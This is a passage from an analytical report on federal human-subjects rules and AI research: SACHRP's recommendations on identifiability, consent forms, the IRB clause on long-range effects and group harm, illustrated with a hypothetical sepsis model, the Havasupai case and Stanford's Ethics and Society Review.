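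Giving up identifiability would be an even larger change, since laws other than the Common Rule also use the concept. Tovino (2022), in *Not So Private*, observes that many health laws restrict the use of identifiable data and support the use of de-identified data. If the Secretary removed the distinction from the Common Rule, hospitals would still have to apply it under those other laws.

The reexamination, by contrast, is already a legal duty. Section 46.102(e)(7), as reproduced in UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, requires the agencies to consult experts, including specialists in data matching and reidentification, and to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable private information" "within 1 year" and at least every four years after that. Even if the year is counted from the revised rule's compliance date, which the Congressional Research Service gives as January 21, 2019, the first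 reexamination was due by January 2020 and the next by January 2024.

The committee called the reexamination "overdue" in October 2022, and the agencies do not appear to have published one since. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the requirement to conduct one but did not mention a completed one. The agencies may have done some of the work internally, but unpublished work would not help an IRB interpret the rule.

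The same provision requires the agencies to assess which technologies can turn anonymous data into identifiable data. After public notice and comment, they can list such a technology, and researchers might then need people's consent or an IRB's waiver to use it. In 2017, the agencies expected whole genome sequencing to be among the first candidates. They seem not to have listed it, since the Congressional Research Service states that a genome sequence without identifiers is not readily identifiable.

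Even a prompt reexamination might have disappointed the committee. The agencies wrote in 2017 that they had not decided in advance to change the interpretation, and that apart from the list, the main result might be occasional guidance on existing interpretations. They also said that a listed technology's ability to identify people in an investigator's data does not make the data identifiable unless the investigator applies the technology. If the agencies listed matching by language models, they would restrict researchers who use it to identify people. Researchers who hold data that somebody else could match would be unaffected, although the committee's worry about broken promises applies to their data too.

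HHS's current plans do not mention identifiability. HHS gives "clarifying terminology" as one example of what a revised Common Rule might do, which could include defining that term more clearly.

### The University of Washington and NIH

At least one university has changed its review practice without waiting for the Secretary to act. On August 29, 2025, the University of Washington introduced guidance on AI research that lists the committee's document among its references. The university's human subjects office revised its interpretation of "human subject" because of the risk of reidentification, so some AI research on de-identified data that previously needed no IRB review now needs it. A worksheet helps researchers determine which studies are affected.

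The guidance covers only studies that are led by School of Medicine investigators and either enroll patients of UW Medicine, the university's health system, or use its data, which include much more than clinical records. Researchers must fill in a supplementary form on the risks of AI and how they will reduce them, and the IRB reviews one stage of development at a time. Studies that explore or validate a model without affecting anyone's care are usually eligible for expedited review, and the IRB may waive consent for low-risk secondary research. For most patients, the practical gain is that someone outside the research team examines the plan, although those patients may never hear about the study.

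The team building the sepsis predictor uses records that the hospital's data office has stripped of names. At most hospitals, the study does not count as involving human subjects, but at the University of Washington it might now need IRB review. The federal definition is the same in both places.

The committee had warned about this kind of difference, writing that leaving the problem to individual institutions "risks creating a patchwork of inconsistent protections" and would allow better protected people to benefit at the expense of others. If developers find it easier to get data from hospitals with fewer requirements, those hospitals' patients will bear more of the privacy risk, while patients in Seattle can use the finished model too. The university's policy is still worth having, because the federal solution the committee preferred has not come, and a working policy can show how many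 studies a broader interpretation brings in and how much work they create.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, has approached the problem through access to data. PRIM&R (2026), an organization for research ethics professionals, quotes two proposals from NIH's request for public comment. The first would set requirements for which data should be under "controlled access", meaning researchers must apply to use the data and accept conditions. The second would revise NIH's policy on sharing genomic data to simplify and harmonize the requirements. Such rules can apply across the country, but only to data that researchers share under NIH's policies.

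Controlled access can also address misuse that doesn't involve identifying anyone. In January 2026, the *New York Times* reported that people had misused genetic data from more than 20,000 American children for "race science". PRIM&R and AAHRPP, which accredits institutions' research protection programs, cited the newspaper's account of how researchers obtained and used data from an NIH-funded study of children's brain development. Parents could object to that use even if nobody identified their children. The two organizations told NIH in March that it may need to invest more in oversight, so that only eligible researchers receive the data and use them only for purposes NIH approved.

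## Consent and risks to groups

Most AI studies that use existing records do not seek consent, because they have no human subjects, are exempt or qualify for a waiver. SACHRP expected only a minority to require consent. It thought the required consent form was poorly suited even to those studies, partly because the form must mention the research's possible benefits to other people but not its possible harms to them. The committee found the same imbalance in the criteria IRBs use to approve research.

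### What the form leaves out

The Common Rule lists what researchers must tell each subject. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) includes "any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts to the subject" (section 46.116(b)(2)) and "any benefits to the subject or to others" (section 46.116(b)(3)). SACHRP was right that the provision on benefits covers other people while the provision on risks covers only the subject. However, it quoted the provision on risks without the word "reasonably", which makes the duty sound broader than it is.

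The consent form for a sepsis study that gives patients a sensor wristband would list possible skin irritation as a risk and possible help for future patients as a benefit. If the sensor works poorly on dark skin, the finished model may lead to worse care for future patients with dark skin, but the form does not have to include that risk.

However, an IRB can ask for more than the minimum. Researchers must provide the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" before deciding whether to participate, and an IRB may require extra information if it would meaningfully add to the protection of subjects' rights and welfare. The committee discussed neither provision, but an IRB could use either to require that the wristband form mention the sensor.

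Disclosure would not remove the risk. In their bioethics journal editorial *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out that people who decline to take part are still exposed to group harm if others in their group agree. A patient who refuses the wristband avoids the skin irritation, but the hospital may still use the model on her next year.

The committee's other objection concerns section 46.116(b)(9). If a study collects identifiable private information, the consent form must say either that researchers might remove the identifiers and then use or share the information for future studies without asking again, or that they will not use or share it for future studies, even without identifiers. The committee thought this requirement reflected "an overly simplified concept of identifiability", because someone may later reconnect the data with the person. It wanted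 forms to disclose that risk explicitly.

The request is reasonable and needs no change in the rule. Neither statement is false, but many readers will assume that nobody can recognize them once their names are removed. The wristband form could add that someone with other information about a patient might still work out which readings are hers.

The committee did not discuss two other problems that AI raises for the consent form. Subjects may withdraw at any time, but deleting a patient's readings from a file does not remove their influence from a model already trained on them. The rule requires forms to explain the consequences of withdrawal when appropriate, and a form could include this warning under that requirement. The rule also provides for a statement about commercial profit from biospecimens, but not from data. A hospital that plans to sell its sepsis model could therefore leave that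 plan out of the form and still include every element the rule lists.

Speakers at OHRP's 2024 workshop on AI disagreed about how much researchers should tell subjects when using AI to run a study, according to OHRP's summary report. Hugo Campos, who represents participants in a large NIH research program, thought researchers should always disclose it. Craig Lipset, who works on clinical trial design, saw no need to tell subjects about software that only helped recruit them, but thought they should know how researchers use their data.

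Asking more people for consent can also make a model worse. Benjamin Silverman, the senior IRB chair at the hospital system Mass General Brigham, told the workshop that people who enroll in studies are generally not representative of the population. A model built only from the records of patients who agreed might work less well for the kinds of people who tend to refuse.

### The clause on long-range effects

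Section 46.111(a)(2) requires an IRB to find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and "the importance of the knowledge" researchers can expect to gain. But under the same rule, the IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy, among the risks. An IRB may therefore count new knowledge as a benefit to society without counting the harm that people may do with it.

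The committee's argument has four steps:

1. The most important harms of AI research fall on groups, for example when a model profiles them or reinforces an existing bias.
2. Most IRBs would read the clause on long-range effects as preventing them from protecting groups against these harms.
3. IRBs may still count the benefits to society.
4. An IRB can therefore approve an AI study without weighing its most important harms.

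The committee added that regulated research is a "public enterprise", so its review should balance public and private interests on both sides.

The first step is the weakest, because the committee gave no evidence that harms to groups outweigh harms to individuals. The second step is a prediction about how IRBs behave, but others share it. Waeiss and colleagues go further and write that the United States is the only country that prohibits research ethics committees from considering downstream consequences.

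Without the clause, IRB members who dislike a bail policy could block a study because its findings might support that policy. That concern is a good reason for the clause, but the long-range benefits of a study are often as speculative as its long-range harms. The concern therefore justifies caution about both and does not explain why an IRB should count only the benefits.

SACHRP had defended the clause seven months earlier, calling it a "useful boundary" in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). There, the committee asked IRBs to consider risks to people outside a study, such as the family of someone who receives an experimental vaccine. It limited this duty by "causal proximity", meaning how directly the harm results from the research.

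One of SACHRP's examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. An IRB should consider whether the findings could stigmatize these families, because that would be a direct effect of the research. If officials later used the findings to put the families under surveillance, the harm would depend on other people's decisions and fall outside the IRB's responsibility.

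The test is hard to apply to predictive models. For example, the committee's table of examples includes a study of whether credit scores predict academic and professional performance, and lists discrimination against low-income applicants for medical residencies as a possible harm. But that discrimination would happen only once a residency program used the scores, so under the test it looks like a remote harm that an IRB should ignore.

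The earlier text would also apply to few AI studies. It recommends that IRBs review risks to people outside a study only when those risks are greater than minimal, and it acknowledges that research on data without identifiers may harm groups without coming before an IRB. It leaves sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to address that harm.

### A model trained on the wrong patients

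The committee traced the potential harms of AI to unrecognized limitations or biases in datasets, such as data that "do not represent the population to which its conclusions will be applied". Researchers may not notice the problem, because in most AI research the dataset is assembled separately from the research itself.

Suppose the sepsis team tests its model on the records of 1,000 patients who had sepsis, 50 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. The model detects 80% of cases in the majority and 40% in the minority, which is 760 + 20 = 780 cases, so the team reports a detection rate of 78%. A second hospital, where half of the sepsis patients belong to the minority, then adopts the model. At the same rates, it detects 400 + 200 = 600 of 1,000 cases there, or 60%, and misses 300 of the 500 cases in the minority.

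The team could have discovered this by reporting the two groups separately. With 50 minority patients, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a result of 40% would be clearly worse than 80%. With only five, the team would have found two cases and missed three, which shows very little.

The problem does not harm the 50 patients whose records revealed it, because their illness is over. Silverman also said at the workshop that bias in a dataset affects future patients, and that the regulations tell IRBs not to consider future risks. An IRB that reads the regulations as he does would find no harm in the development study.

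But the IRB can ask about the 50 patients on other grounds. The rule requires sound research design and equitable selection of subjects, and the committee expected equitable selection to be one of the main protections in AI studies. A model's accuracy for each group is a matter of study quality, so an IRB can ask about it without predicting social policy. IRBs disagree about whether this is their job, according to Eric Mah, a research administrator at the University of California, San Diego, who was a SACHRP member when he spoke at the workshop.

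The clause matters less once the hospital tests the model in a study on patients who are currently ill. A missed case then harms a subject directly, so the IRB has to consider that harm. The committee saw no clear difference between developing and validating a model, which is true for the people in the datasets but not for patients whose doctors act on the model's warnings.

### The Havasupai blood samples

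The only case of group harm the committee names, that of the Havasupai, predates modern AI. The Havasupai are a tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood from tribe members, who believed it was for diabetes research. The consent form referred more broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migrations of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon.

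Amy Harmon reported in the *New York Times* in April 2010 that the university's governing board had agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and return the samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the researchers had broken the law.

The Havasupai case supports the committee's claim that research can harm a group even if nobody identifies an individual, because a paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai describes members who never gave blood as well as those who did. But the case is poor evidence that the most important harms fall on groups, because individual donors also had a serious complaint about how researchers used their blood.

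The current rule would not necessarily prevent this from happening again. A consent form could state that researchers might remove the donors' names and use the samples in other studies, without specifying which ones. A later researcher who received the samples without identifiers would ordinarily not be doing human subjects research, even if the samples were still labeled with the tribe's name.

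Tribes have some protection because they are sovereign. For example, the Common Rule generally requires studies at several US institutions to use a single IRB, but it makes an exception if tribal law requires further review. A religious minority cannot pass a law requiring researchers to consult it. The committee observed that many groups lack the recognition tribes have, although their members may feel just as strongly about their shared values.

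### Algorithms and individuals

In its *Comments regarding SACHRP AI Framework* (2022), the World Privacy Forum argued that the committee's draft paid too little attention to individuals and that harm can come from algorithms, faulty hardware or a misreading of the results as well as from datasets. The objection had little effect, as SACHRP attributed the potential harms of AI to datasets alone in the July text, *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and again in October.

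The World Privacy Forum's main evidence was a face recognition test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covered 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, and used more than 18 million images of about 8.5 million people. According to the Forum, the images were so clean and complete that the problems must have come from the algorithms rather than the dataset.

That conclusion goes too far. NIST controlled the test images, but the developers had already trained their algorithms on other images. An algorithm trained on few Black faces could fail even on a perfect set of test images. NIST suggested training data as a possible explanation, since some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the usual higher rate of false matches for Asian faces.

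At the 2024 workshop, Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, described a better example for the Forum, an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated the Black patients as healthier. Even accurate cost records covering every patient would have produced the same result, because cost was the wrong measure of need.

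The committee recognizes this kind of harm in its recommendations, warning that data on past practice may falsely validate differences between groups. But an IRB that read only the committee's answer on bias might check whether the records were representative without asking what the model was predicting.

The complaint about individuals is less persuasive against the final text, much of which concerns individual privacy. But the Forum gave a useful example of how harms to groups and to individuals can combine. Some companies calculate credit scores for whole neighborhoods, often from more than 1,000 factors. The federal law on credit reports does not cover these scores because they do not describe individuals. Some businesses apply them to individuals anyway, especially in marketing, so they may treat a person as a bad risk because of her neighbors.

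### Who should judge effects on society

Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, suggest it is time to consider whether current regulations prohibit a full ethical review of research that may harm groups. Their reasons are the harms that may arise from AI and the greater likelihood that research on large health datasets will affect public policy.

Waeiss and colleagues share the concern but do not want IRBs to take on the task. They write that IRBs are overburdened, their members are often poorly trained, and there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants. Mah, too, warned the workshop about "mission creep".

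IRBs can also find it hard to decide which group to protect. Waeiss and colleagues credit Doerr and Meeder with observing that researchers can create groups through their analysis, and the Forum made a similar point. A model might sort patients into a "high-risk" category that nobody had thought of. Its members do not know they belong to it, so they have no organization that an IRB could consult.

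These objections are strong against asking IRBs to predict the social consequences of every model, but weaker against a narrower duty, such as checking a model's accuracy for groups that researchers can already identify. Canada's research ethics policy, which the committee cited in its text on non-subjects, recognizes that some research poses risks to communities' interests.

Waeiss and colleagues prefer to make researchers responsible. Their main example is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which the committee also listed as a useful tool. Researchers who apply for a grant describe the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and commit to ways of reducing them. A faculty panel from several fields works with them on the statement. The researchers receive no money from the participating grant program until they complete the process.

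In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues published an evaluation of the review's first year, based on an AI grant program at Stanford. All the researchers who answered the survey were willing to submit future projects, and 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%, which corresponds to only about 26 answers). The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and unrepresentative datasets.

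The results are encouraging, but the evaluation did not measure whether the changes prevented harm. Three of the editorial's four authors, Waeiss, Levi and Magnus, also worked on the evaluation, so they are recommending a program they helped develop. They admit that the program would be hard to expand, because reviewing thousands of proposals would take a lot of faculty time and could become a routine checklist.

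### The requests on groups

The committee made two requests to the Secretary about groups:

- establish forums and other ways to discuss how to protect the interests of groups that AI research predictably affects, leading eventually to regulatory guidance
- use those discussions to issue formal guidance, so that HHS considers the expected benefits and harms to such groups when it decides whether to fund AI research.

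The committee thought that protecting individual members of a group was not enough, because AI can obscure reasoning and make "due process" difficult. A patient who does not know why a model gave her a low priority cannot easily challenge the decision. The committee also doubted that all groups would value the benefits of AI research equally, especially outside medicine, where people agree less about what counts as a public good.

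The request on funding is the more promising of the two. The clause on long-range effects restricts IRBs, not funders, so a funder can still ask what a model may do to people after the study ends. A funder can also examine projects that are exempt or have no human subjects. The main limitation is that the Secretary controls only HHS funding, while the committee was particularly concerned about research outside biomedicine, much of which is funded by other agencies or by companies.

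OHRP's September 2024 workshop was roughly the kind of forum the committee had in mind, although it covered AI research as a whole and most speakers were professionals. The speakers disagreed even about whether to involve the public. Reid Blackman, an ethics consultant, thought there were too many models for this to be practical and that the public's input was generally poorly informed. Pencina replied that patients could help design consent forms, and described nurses who had refused to use an algorithm until its developers rebuilt it with their help.

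The workshop did not settle what IRBs should do about group harm. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said that IRBs needed guidance on which AI projects they should review. She also asked how anyone could expect IRBs to work out the answers if the FDA did not yet know how to evaluate tools such as generative AI. Five months later, Waeiss and colleagues still described the ban on considering downstream consequences as in force.

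The AI document's recommendations on groups also rely on the committee's 2021 text on justice. That text started from the Belmont Report, the 1979 federal statement of research ethics, which applies the principle of justice mainly to the selection of subjects. According to PRIM&R's *SACHRP seeks to fill Belmont's gaps around the justice principle*, a guest post about an unfinished draft, the committee also wanted to consider the effects of research on whole communities. In the AI document, the committee summarized the final text as treating publicly funded research as a project of society that depends on public trust.

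An IRB may have to request a copy of SACHRP's recommendations in *Consideration of the Principle of Justice under 45 CFR part 46* (2021). HHS's page for the document, last reviewed in February 2025, has only the title, the date and an email address for requesting a copy.
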